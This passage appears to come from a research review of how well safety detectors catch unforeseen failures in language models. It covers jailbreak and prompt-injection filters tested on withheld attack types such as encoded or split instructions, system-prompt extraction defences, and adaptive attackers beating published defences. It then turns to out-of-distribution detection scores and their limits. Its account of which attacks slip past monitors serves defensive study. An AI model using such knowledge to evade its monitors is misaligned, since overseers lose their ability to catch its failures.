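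The average combines very different results for the two main withheld types. The classifier caught 88.1% of attacks that split an instruction into two pieces for the model to reassemble, but only 18.2% of attacks that disguised the text, for example by encoding or reversing it. The classifier was trained on undisguised attacks, and it probably still detected the split ones because splitting leaves most of an attack's words readable, whereas encoding does not.

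Akhi added just 24 examples of the two types to the training data, and accuracy on a test set built around them rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Using more of the original training data or a larger classifier brought no consistent improvement. In a further test with unfamiliar encodings, the retrained classifier caught 96.0% of malicious encoded prompts, up from 23.3%, but let through only 9.3% of harmless ones, down from 92.0%. It had largely learned to treat encoded text as an attack. A test on a new kind of attack should therefore include harmless prompts in the same form, to show whether the classifier can tell them from attacks.

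Akhi also ran some published filters on the withheld types. One of them, ProtectAI v2, caught every disguised attack, and Akhi suggests that its training data covered more types. An attack is withheld only relative to a particular design set, so a high score on a supposedly new attack is hard to interpret when nobody outside the company can inspect the filter's training data.

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, developed AdvGuard to defend against attacks that try to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. They trained it on three of four attack families at a time and tested it on the fourth. On average, it caught 99.98% of the withheld attacks, with no false alarms.

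One of the four attack families rephrases its questions, one searches for effective strings, one uses a language model trained to attack, and one mutates earlier prompts. But they all try to extract the system prompt, and they tend to do so through a long series of similar queries. AdvGuard is designed to detect such a series by linking each query to the most similar earlier one, picking out groups with unusually high total similarity, and using a neural network to classify the pattern of links. Withholding one family from training therefore still left AdvGuard with examples of the pattern from the other three.

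There were no false alarms for a similar reason. The harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same pool, so that part of the test was a random split. In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues mixed all four attack families with real conversations from the WildChat collection, and AdvGuard flagged 3.40% of the harmless queries. They also tried it on jailbreaks, which have a different goal from extracting a system prompt. It caught 93.65% of them but flagged 10.11% of harmless queries. The jailbreak experiment comes close to a withheld-behaviour test, though some of the data used to develop the system seems to have contained jailbreaks.

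*AttentionSwitch* is the other case with almost no drop. It rejected about as many attacks when its designers trained it only on plainly harmful requests as when they added two families of jailbreak. The test used nine kinds of attack, but six of them are similar, since they all run automated searches for strings of tokens to add to a harmful request. The five models also rejected between 43% and 87% of the attacks without any defence. The designers trained *AttentionSwitch* to produce the refusals that each model already gave, so the method mainly had to make an existing response more reliable. Even on the weakest model, it raised rejections from 43.2% to 93.1%.

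In these studies, a defence's success against a withheld attack seems to depend on whether the attack preserves the signal that the defence uses. AdvGuard uses a pattern that all four families produce, and *AttentionSwitch* probably relies on the model recognising a harmful request that remains visible in the prompt. Akhi's classifier apparently relied on wording, which encoding destroys. This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies tested it directly. They also differ in their models, data and measures, and neither Akhi's classifier nor AdvGuard uses activations.

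One of Fomin's experiments comes closer to a direct test. Two of the datasets contain plainly harmful requests, and their activations resemble each other more than they resemble those of other datasets. The probe caught 71.1% of these requests when Fomin withheld one of the two datasets at a time from training, but 44.6% when Fomin withheld both. The test requests were the same, but the probe had no longer trained on a closely similar dataset. Withholding all the jailbreak datasets together made almost no difference, with 69.8% caught instead of 70.8%, perhaps because these datasets had less in common.

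### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence on fixed prompts, however unfamiliar, doesn't show how it performs against an attacker who adapts to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reported that adaptive attackers beat 12 published defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts, although the original evaluations of most had reported attack success rates near zero. They argue that a defence's robustness is its performance against the strongest possible attacker, and that a fixed list of attacks or a generic automated attack with a small budget can't establish it.

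Some designers now include adaptive attacks in their own evaluations. When two automated attacks were run directly against models protected by *AttentionSwitch*, the models rejected 85.23% of the attempts on average. With fixed prompts from the same two attacks, the version trained only on plainly harmful requests rejected about 95%. Adaptation thus raised the attacks' success rate from roughly 5% to 15%. The protected models still did much better than undefended ones, which rejected about 59%. But both attacks were general-purpose methods, and an attack designed around how *AttentionSwitch* works might succeed more often.

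The word "adaptive" can also mean less than this. Nayan and colleagues placed AdvGuard between a model and two attacks that revise their queries based on the answers, and the attacks recovered the exact system prompt in at most 1% of cases. But nobody redesigned these attacks to avoid producing a series of similar queries, which is the pattern AdvGuard needs. Nayan and colleagues also exclude attackers who spread their queries over several accounts, which would hide that pattern. A claim of robustness to adaptive attacks is therefore informative only if it describes what the attacker knew and could change.

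### Failures without an attacker

Testing against an adaptive attacker is clearly relevant to jailbreaks, because people who want to misuse a model will look for weaknesses. The same test is less obviously suited to rare anomalies or accidental faults. Fomin treats withheld datasets and adaptive attacks as measures of different things.

Kang and colleagues compared images with random fog or snow to images in which an optimiser had adjusted the fog or snow to mislead the classifier. The random versions did little harm, but the optimised ones led to confident mistakes, even though the optimised snowflakes were fainter. A classifier that fails on optimised snow may therefore work well in almost all real snow.

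The important measure for accidental failures is the detector's miss rate. If 100 unrelated accidental failures occur in a day and the detector misses 5% of them, about five get through. An attacker who finds one kind of failure that the detector misses can repeat it 100 times, and all 100 will get through. But rejecting the detector for that reason would mean no longer catching the other 95 or so accidental failures.

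However, this argument requires the failures to be unrelated, and failures often share a cause. If a model has learned one unwanted behaviour that occurs 100 times a day, the detector may catch it every time or never. A 5% miss rate across many different behaviours then means a 5% chance of missing all 100 failures every day. Testers also have to measure the miss rate on failures they know about, and failures nobody foresaw may be harder to detect. The withheld-behaviour test addresses this problem more directly than an adaptive attacker does, but it needs many different behaviours. A test on two or three gives only a rough idea of how well a method will detect the next one.

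Choosing between finished models can have some of the same effect as training a model against a detector, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all with some hidden fault, and each has an independent 5% chance of escaping the detector. The probability that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and a developer who releases the version with the fewest alarms will tend to pick it. A test on randomly chosen faulty models would therefore make the detector look much safer than it is. A suitable test for methods used this way would repeat the same selection and then count the faults that survive it.

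Adaptive search is also useful when there is no attacker. For example, Kang and colleagues argue that optimised fog tests self-driving cars more rigorously than random fog does. A large fleet will eventually drive through conditions that a small random sample would miss, and an optimiser can find some of them in advance. Latent adversarial training relies on a similar idea.

If a strong search finds no way to cause a particular failure unnoticed, the defence can probably handle accidental failures of that kind too. If the search does find a way, developers still need to know how likely ordinary use is to produce anything similar. Kang and colleagues could compare optimised snow with random snow because they had a program that generated both. Nobody has a generator of typical cases for a language model's unknown failures, so it is much harder to tell whether a weakness found by an optimiser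 would ever matter in ordinary use.

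## Out-of-distribution detection and how its scores work

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that are unlike a model's training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the picture, but an ordinary one can only label it as one of the foods in its training data. A designer needs only normal examples to build an OOD detector, along with a score that measures how far a new input departs from them. Researchers developed most of these scores for image classifiers and later applied them to language models.

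A language model's training data is a poor standard for what is normal, because it covers much of the public web and outsiders rarely know what it contains. Researchers therefore usually compare inputs with a trusted set that represents the intended use. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) treats toxic messages as out-of-distribution for a detector whose reference set is non-toxic conversation, although the model's training text surely contained many toxic messages.

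### New content and new style

An input can be unfamiliar in its content, which researchers call semantic shift, or in its style, which they call covariate shift or background shift. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) illustrates semantic shift with a flight-booking assistant that receives a request for meal vouchers. It illustrates background shift with a classifier that learned to tell positive from negative film reviews and now receives book reviews. Both kinds of review use similar words of praise, such as "best", but the text around those words differs.

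A classifier should abstain on new content, for which it may have no right answer, but it may still classify familiar content correctly when only the style is new. *COOkeD* (2025) therefore counts familiar categories in a new style as normal. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, defines the detector's task more broadly, as rejecting any input dissimilar to the training set, and expects a classifier trained on photographs of dogs to fail on drawings of dogs. The broader definition seems better for catching attacks, since a harmful request encoded in Base64 is familiar content in an unfamiliar style.

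Researchers also distinguish near OOD inputs, which resemble the normal data, from far OOD inputs, which obviously differ from it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise BBC news articles, so articles from CNN and the Daily Mail were near OOD and transcripts of casual chats were far OOD. Near OOD inputs are harder to detect but can still cause failures. For example, the model often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

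Near OOD and far OOD can mean different things in different fields. In the image benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022), near OOD data differs from the normal data only in content, while far OOD data also differs clearly in style. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the near OOD data includes CIFAR-100, a similar set with other categories. In Ren and colleagues' example, the near OOD articles cover similar topics to the normal ones and differ mainly in publisher.

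### Scores from a classifier's output

A classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (sum over j of exp(zⱼ)).

The simplest OOD score, maximum softmax probability, is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, and the detector flags an input when this score is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that the score is a misleading measure of confidence. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise a top probability of 91% on average. But real digits usually scored even higher, so the score could still usually rank noise below digits.

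The score assumes that normal inputs clearly belong to one category and that unfamiliar inputs leave the classifier undecided. That makes it poorly suited to detecting new styles. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* explains why by splitting an input into content, which depends on the category, and style, which doesn't. By Bayes' rule,

p(category | input) ∝ p(content | category) × p(category).

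The style term is the same for every category, so it cancels out. An ideal classifier would be equally confident about a film review and a book review that use the same words of praise. Real classifiers may also pick up some style, but the score does not require it.

Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits. The logits (10, 0, 0) and (5, −5, −5) give identical probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps this information:

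E(x) = −T × log(sum over i of exp(zᵢ/T)).

T is a constant, often set to 1. With T = 1, the two sets of logits have energies of about −10 and −5, and the detector treats the input with the higher energy as more anomalous. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a normal photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

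The energy score assumes that normal inputs produce larger logits than unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to bring this about by lowering the energy of the training data. But the standard training loss depends only on differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 without changing the loss. Training therefore does not guarantee that energy tracks how familiar an input is. *TriScore* (2026) notes that some categories also have larger logits regardless of the evidence in a particular input, and subtracts each category's average logit on normal data before computing the energy.

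### Distances between activations

Other scores use the activations at an inner layer and measure how far a new input lies from the normal ones. Ordinary distance is a poor measure, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each departure relative to the usual variation in its direction:

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)).

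Here h is the vector of activations for the new input, μ is the mean of the normal vectors, and C is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Some papers omit the square root, which doesn't change the ranking.

Suppose there are only two coordinates, the mean is (0, 0), the variances are 1 and 100, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The formula becomes D = √(x²/1 + y²/100).

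- For the point (5, 0), D = √(25/1 + 0) = 5.
- For the point (0, 20), D = √(0 + 400/100) = 2.

In ordinary distance, (0, 20) is four times as far from the mean as (5, 0). But the second coordinate typically varies by about 10, so (0, 20) is only two standard deviations out, while (5, 0) is five. If the normal points follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 13.5% of them have a distance above 2, measured in standard deviations, and only about one in 270,000 has a distance above 5.

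The covariance matrix also accounts for correlations between coordinates. If two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the point (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1 and (2, −2) has a distance of about 8.9. Each coordinate is equally far from its mean in both cases, but (2, −2) gets a larger distance because the two coordinates usually rise and fall together.

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the version that most later work builds on. They computed a separate mean for each category and one covariance matrix for all of them, and used the distance to the nearest mean as the score. This assumes that the categories form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. In support, Lee and colleagues note that such clouds would lead to the kind of formula a softmax classifier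 uses. However, other distributions can lead to the same formula, and Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested real activations in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and found that the categories were not Gaussian.

Even with Gaussian data, an anomaly can have an unusually small distance. In the two-coordinate example, the average squared distance of normal points is 2. A tight cluster of anomalies around (0, 10) has squared distances of about 1, so the detector would rank them as more normal than the average normal point. Saghir found this pattern in a small language model. The hateful messages' centre was farther from the reference mean than the ordinary messages' centre, but the hateful messages were so tightly grouped that they tended to get lower scores.

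Sun and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption by using nearest neighbours. They scale every activation vector to length 1, measure the distance from the new vector to each stored normal vector, and take the k-th smallest distance as the score. Suppose the normal points form two tight, equally large clusters around (10, 0) and (0, 10). A single Gaussian fitted to them has its mean at (5, 5), so it gives that point a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although no normal point is near it. After scaling, the clusters lie around (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the point moves to about (0.71, 0.71), roughly 0.77 from either cluster, so a nearest-neighbour detector would flag it.

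The remaining assumption is that anomalies lie far from all the normal examples. Results also depend on k, which Sun and colleagues set to 50 for CIFAR-10. With k = 1, a single bad example in the trusted set is enough to make similar failures look normal. With k = 50, it takes about 50 such examples, but a harmless kind of input with fewer than 50 examples may look anomalous. The detector also has to store the normal vectors and search them for every input. *ReMaD* (2026) notes that this could require substantial resources for large datasets, while Sun and colleagues report that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of images.

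### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and can compute how likely a new input is under that distribution. Using a low likelihood as a sign of an anomaly goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. Language models are generative models of text, and their usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × (sum over t of log p(token t | earlier tokens))).

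If a model gives the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Perplexity divides the text's log probability by the number of tokens, n, because the total probability of a text shrinks as it gets longer. Unlike maximum softmax probability, perplexity depends on every word, so both new content and new style can raise it.

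This approach assumes that unfamiliar inputs have a lower likelihood than normal ones, which can be false even if the model is perfect. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most likely sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect a different coin. Similarly, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* reports that a perplexity detector can miss repetitive text because repetition makes each next word easy to predict. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

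Mahalanobis distance is closely related to likelihood, because under a Gaussian distribution the negative log-likelihood equals half the squared distance plus a constant. It therefore shares part of the problem that *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* describes. Changing a coordinate's units leaves the distance unchanged, because the variance rescales too, but a nonlinear transformation such as squaring can change which points look unusual.

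### Setting the threshold

To turn a score into a decision, the designer chooses an acceptable false alarm rate and sets the threshold from the scores of trusted examples, without needing any anomalies. With 1,000 trusted examples and a target of 1%, the designer sorts the scores from most normal to most anomalous and puts the threshold at the 990th, so that ten examples lie above it. These examples should be separate from the ones used to fit the detector, whose scores would be too normal. A mean and covariance matrix fit the data they were computed from better than new data, and a stored vector is its own nearest neighbour.

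The threshold is an estimate, so with 1,000 examples and a target of 1%, the real false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. That is too few examples to set a threshold for the rate of one in 11,000 that the earlier base-rate example required, since even the highest trusted score would probably be too low. The estimate also holds only while ordinary inputs resemble the trusted set, and it doesn't measure how many failures the detector will catch.

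Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, then report the share of OOD inputs that also pass. They call this share FPR95, and lower is better. A "false positive" here is an OOD input that the detector accepted as normal, the opposite of a false alarm.

### Applying the scores to a language model

A designer could compute maximum softmax probability or energy at each token of a language model, but many different words may be a good continuation, so a model that spreads its probability over many words has not necessarily received an unfamiliar input. Distances between activations avoid this problem, but the model produces a vector for every token at every layer, and the designer has to reduce these to something a formula can compare.

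Ren and colleagues averaged the final-layer vectors over all tokens of the input and fitted a Gaussian to the averages from 10,000 BBC articles. They fitted another to the reference summaries to score the model's output as well. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that averaging can hide differences. For example, two tokens with the values 1 and −1 have the same average as two tokens with the value 0. Text length can also distort the result, because averages over a few tokens vary more than averages over many. In one of Saghir's tests, a detector's AUROC on spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when the comparison used only messages of similar length.

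Ren and colleagues also found that it helps to compare each text with text in general. They fitted a background Gaussian to a broad sample of web text and used

relative score = D²(trusted data) − D².

A text that is unusual by any standard is far from both the trusted data and the background data, so much of that distance cancels out in the score. A positive score means the text fits the background data better than it fits the trusted data.

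The size of the vectors also makes the covariance matrix hard to estimate. For Llama 3 8B, with 4,096 numbers per token and layer, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With only 1,000 trusted examples, the data don't vary in more than 3,000 directions, so the inverse C⁻¹ doesn't exist. One remedy is to add a small constant to the variance in every direction, as Saghir does. Another is to keep only the directions in which the trusted data vary most, called the top principal components. *TrajGuard* (2026) reduces the vectors in this way and also corrects the covariance matrix, but it requires examples of harm because it also fits a Gaussian to malicious prompts.

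Dropping directions can hide an anomaly. In the two-coordinate example, the top principal component is the second coordinate, which has variance 100. A detector that keeps only this coordinate gives (0, 20) a distance of 2 and (5, 0) a distance of zero, so (5, 0) looks normal even though it is the more anomalous point.

The designer must also choose a layer or combine several. Lee and colleagues used a weighted sum of the scores from all layers and fitted the weights on validation samples, which can bring examples of anomalies into the design set. Raising an alarm whenever any layer exceeds its own threshold produces many more false alarms. With 32 layers, each with a 1% false alarm rate and independent errors, about 28% of ordinary inputs would trigger an alarm, so the threshold must be set on the combined score.

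*AdaptiveGuard* applies the method to a language model that filters prompts. It averages the token vectors at the second-to-last layer, computes one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, and flags an input that is far from both. Johnston and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour comparisons on the activations of their test models. They also tried a score that counts the active sparse autoencoder features that never appeared in the trusted set.

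## What a decade of out-of-distribution detection showed

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the closest precedent for catching failures that nobody specified. The designer fits a detector to normal examples, and testers then try it on kinds of input the designer never described. Researchers have studied this for image classifiers since about 2016, in hundreds of papers.

### The first baselines

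Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline flags an input when a classifier's top probability is low. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that simple scores of this kind still tend to match the best results, even on harder benchmarks.

Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models trained on photographs gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the training photographs themselves. This was surprising because generative models had seemed a more principled choice. It happened partly because the house-number images are plainer. Their pixel values have a similar average to those of the photographs but vary less, so they lie near the middle of the distribution, where the likelihood is high. Later researchers also blamed the architecture of some generative models.

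Li and colleagues argue that the problem would remain even with a perfect model. An ideal detector would rank inputs by the ratio

p(input | anomalous) / p(input | normal),

and a generative model of normal data supplies only the denominator. In their example, normal values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while anomalies follow the same curve with mean 2. A perfect model of the normal data has its peak at 0, and its likelihoods give an AUROC of about 0.86. If one moves the model's peak far to the left, it becomes useless as a description of the normal data, but the AUROC rises to 0.92, the highest possible value. The detector now simply treats larger numbers as more anomalous.

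The displaced model does better only because the anomalies happen to lie on the right. If their mean were −2, its AUROC would be about 0.08, while the accurate model's would still be 0.86. An accurate model is therefore safer when nobody knows where the anomalies will be, although it will rarely be the best detector of any particular kind of anomaly.

The same thing happens with real data. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to a classifier's activations for each category of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then made the fit worse in steps, by moving the covariance matrix towards one that treats all directions alike, and detection improved at every step.

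Deliberate attacks were a harder test for detectors. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors of adversarial examples and got past all of them.

### The OpenOOD benchmark

For years, researchers chose their own test sets, which made their results hard to compare. *OpenOOD* introduced shared test sets in 2022, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended them to ImageNet and compared about 40 methods. The 2025 survey *Towards Open World Detection* still describes OpenOOD as the way to standardise such tests.

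Each benchmark has a set of normal images, a near OOD group and a far OOD group. For the full 1,000-category version of ImageNet, the near group contains 49,000 images from other categories of a larger ImageNet collection and 5,879 hand-selected images. The far group contains photographs of plants and animals, pictures of textures, and a mixed collection. Careful selection matters because more than half of the images in some older test sets showed objects from the normal categories, as Balachandran recounts in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026). Zhang and colleagues removed over a thousand overlapping images from each of two datasets they used with CIFAR-10.

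ImageNet has so many categories that it is hard to say which other images are similar in content. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted its OOD datasets into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them. The gap in detector performance between the two groups on ImageNet is partly a result of this sorting.

The table shows AUROCs for some of the scores. ASH, the only one not yet introduced, removes most of the activations at a late layer before computing a score.

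| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

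No method was best in every test. Of these six, nearest neighbours did best on CIFAR-10 but second worst on the near group for ImageNet, while ASH did worst on CIFAR-10 but best on ImageNet. The ranking also depends on the classifier's architecture. ASH lost much of its advantage on transformers, the architecture that language models use, while relative Mahalanobis distance worked better on them.

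Progress on near OOD inputs has been slow. Zhang and colleagues got their best result on the near group for ImageNet, 0.82, by combining ASH with a training technique that distorts and mixes images. The softmax baseline, which was several years older, scored 0.76 without any such training.

More recent results seem similar. Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers with ImageNet as the normal data, and set thresholds that let 95% of normal images pass. At those thresholds, scores based on the classifier's output, including softmax and energy, also let through more than 60% of OOD images on average. Balachandran compared plain Mahalanobis distance with a newer kind of detector that switches off parts of a model's attention and measures how its activations change. The newer detector was not meaningfully better across 19 settings with images, text and documents.

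Zhang and colleagues also tested detectors on normal images that look different from those in training. They added blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of the familiar categories to the normal test images, and counted it as a mistake if a detector ranked them as anomalous. AUROC on the near group fell by more than 10 points for most methods, and from 0.76 to 0.61 for the softmax baseline.

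These are false alarms on harmless novelty, but some may be useful because the classifier probably misclassified some of the flagged images. Its accuracy was only 54% on the enlarged set of normal images, compared with 76% on the original set. Whether an alarm on a blurred dog is a mistake depends on whether the user wants to find new categories or likely errors.

### Learning from known outliers

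If a detector trained only on normal data doesn't recognise anomalies well, developers can train it on some anomalies too. In outlier exposure, they train a classifier to label normal images as usual and to give every category the same probability on a set of outliers. They hope it will then also be uncertain about other unfamiliar images.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and outliers from 597 other categories. The AUROC on the near group was 0.88, the highest of any method, compared with 0.80 for the softmax baseline. On the far group it was 0.81, below the 0.83 that relative Mahalanobis distance achieved without any outliers. They explain that the outliers resembled one of the datasets in the near group but not the images in the far group.

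Li and colleagues got a similar result by giving a classifier an extra category for everything unfamiliar. They trained it to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of unfamiliar things. It then classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Training a detector on known outliers therefore mainly helps it catch similar ones, much as training a filter on known jailbreaks mainly helps it catch similar jailbreaks.

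Outlier exposure can also make the classifier worse at its main task. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, it reduced accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by more than 10 points. The classifier had learned to be uncertain about unusual-looking pictures, including ones it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

Outliers can also influence a detector in less visible ways. Many scores have settings, such as the number of neighbours, and Zhang and colleagues point out that some early researchers chose them using the same anomalies on which they later reported results. In the first version of OpenOOD, some categories of training outliers also appeared in the test, so methods that used those outliers were partly doing ordinary classification. Version 1.5 keeps the categories for training, tuning and testing separate. Designers can still use outliers to choose settings, so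 a good score on OpenOOD doesn't always mean that a method was developed without anomalies.

### When detection can be learned

These difficulties might only mean that researchers haven't found the right method yet. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022), which won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, examined mathematically when any method could succeed. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the results from error rates to AUROC.

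They consider a collection of situations that a detector might face, each with its own normal data and its own anomalies. The learner sees n normal examples and no anomalies. Detection is learnable if some method A satisfies

E[R(A(S)) − R*] ≤ ε(n)

in every situation in the collection. S is the sample of normal examples, A(S) is the detector that the method builds from it, R is that detector's expected error, and R* is the lowest error that any detector of the permitted type could achieve. E averages over samples, and ε(n) must shrink to zero as n grows. The error counts confusion between normal categories as well as missed anomalies and false alarms. The method doesn't have to be perfect, but with enough data it must come close to the best available detector, whichever anomalies turn up.

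No method can do this if the collection contains every possible situation, because normal and anomalous inputs may overlap. Suppose that half of normal inputs are type A and half are type B, and that half of all inputs in use are anomalies. If the anomalies are also type B, accepting B causes errors on 50% of inputs, while flagging it causes errors on 25%. If the anomalies are instead type C, the best detector accepts B and makes no errors, while flagging B causes errors on 25%. The learner sees the same normal data in both situations, so it has to treat B the same way in both. Whichever rule it chooses, it will do 25 percentage points worse than the best detector in one of the situations, and more normal data won't help.

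Detection can be impossible even when normal inputs and anomalies don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that fully connected networks, a basic type of neural network, can learn detection across all non-overlapping situations if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Intuitively, if the number is finite, the learner will eventually have seen practically every normal input and can flag the rest. If it is infinite, there are always gaps between the examples, and nothing in the data shows whether a gap belongs to normal inputs or to anomalies.

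Although an activation vector can take only finitely many values, no trusted set could cover more than a negligible fraction of them. A vector of 4,096 activations, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^65,536 possible values, a number with nearly 20,000 digits.

If the collection contains only a finite number of normal distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. Roughly, for each kind of normal data, one detector must be close to the best possible against every kind of anomaly in the collection. The example with types A, B and C violates this condition because the two situations require opposite decisions about B. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when the anomalies clearly differ from normal images in both content and style (the far OOD case). They do not expect any algorithm to work in every case.

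Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. The definition above is uniform: the same ε(n) must hold in every situation. They show that several impossible cases become possible under a non-uniform definition, which lets the amount of data needed vary by situation. This is an improvement, but a developer who doesn't know which situation applies may not know how much data is enough.

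A developer who wants a guarantee has to assume something about the anomalies, as Pichler and colleagues found for backdoors. The assumption can be weak and need not name any particular attack. For example, the developer might assume that anomalies differ clearly from normal inputs. But that assumption is false for failures that closely resemble normal behaviour, which are among those safety researchers most want to catch.

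### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that the usual approach to OOD detection is misconceived. The user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution. A score based on distances between activations measures whether the input has unusual activations, while a score based on the output measures whether the classifier is unsure which category to choose. These scores often match whether the input comes from a different distribution, but they aren't guaranteed to.

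Li and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier didn't need features that distinguish cats from dogs to separate its three categories, so its activations for the two animals overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Output scores can also wrongly flag normal inputs, because an ordinary photograph that contains several objects leaves a classifier uncertain about the label.

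To measure how much information was missing, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of both normal and anomalous images. Ordinary detectors are not trained on the anomalies, so the researchers treat the probe's AUROC as a ceiling for any detector that uses the same activations, though strictly it is a ceiling only for linear ones. Even with a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the probe's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult near-OOD dataset.

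A larger part of the error often came from directions in the activations irrelevant to the anomaly. Li and colleagues used the anomalies to choose a smaller set of principal components and computed Mahalanobis distance only in those. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the probe. But the components that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a designer can't tell which directions to keep without knowing the anomaly.

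Their language example is less convincing. They took a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and tested output scores on two other datasets. With the threshold set so that 95% of normal examples passed, more than 90% of the examples from each of the other datasets also passed. But one of these datasets has the same task and the same three possible answers, so a model that handles it confidently may be generalising well, which Li and colleagues themselves say is often preferable to raising an alarm.

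Balachandran partly answers this by arguing that the benchmark can be at fault instead of the detector. In a test with scanned documents, the attention-based detector had to flag memos as anomalous. Its AUROC was only 0.33, far worse than guessing, because memos were among the documents used to train the model and fit the detector. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.91, and the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.56 to 0.94.

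This mistake seems to be uncommon in standard benchmarks. Balachandran found its typical signs in only one of 24 pairs of normal and OOD datasets, and that pair was probably just difficult. Much of Li and colleagues' argument also still holds after the mistake is corrected. Balachandran describes some anomalies as "decodable but not detectable", because a linear classifier trained with labelled anomalies had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00 across the 19 clean settings, and no detector fitted only to normal data matched it.

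The memo experiment also shows the danger of a trusted set that contains the failure, since the detectors missed memos that the classifier trained with labels separated perfectly.

The force of the wrong-question argument depends on what the detectors are compared with. A probe trained on the anomaly will nearly always beat a detector that has never seen it, but nobody can train such a probe for an unforeseen failure. The detector may still be worth having if it catches some failures that every other safeguard misses and its false alarms are tolerable. The argument does rule out the stronger claim that a good enough description of normal data would by itself make a good detector.

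### Harmful requests to language models

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried OOD scores on a language model. They had two collections of conversations, one in which paid workers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and one in which they tried to provoke it into harmful answers. The researchers fitted a detector to the activations from the ordinary requests and tested whether it gave higher scores to the provocations.

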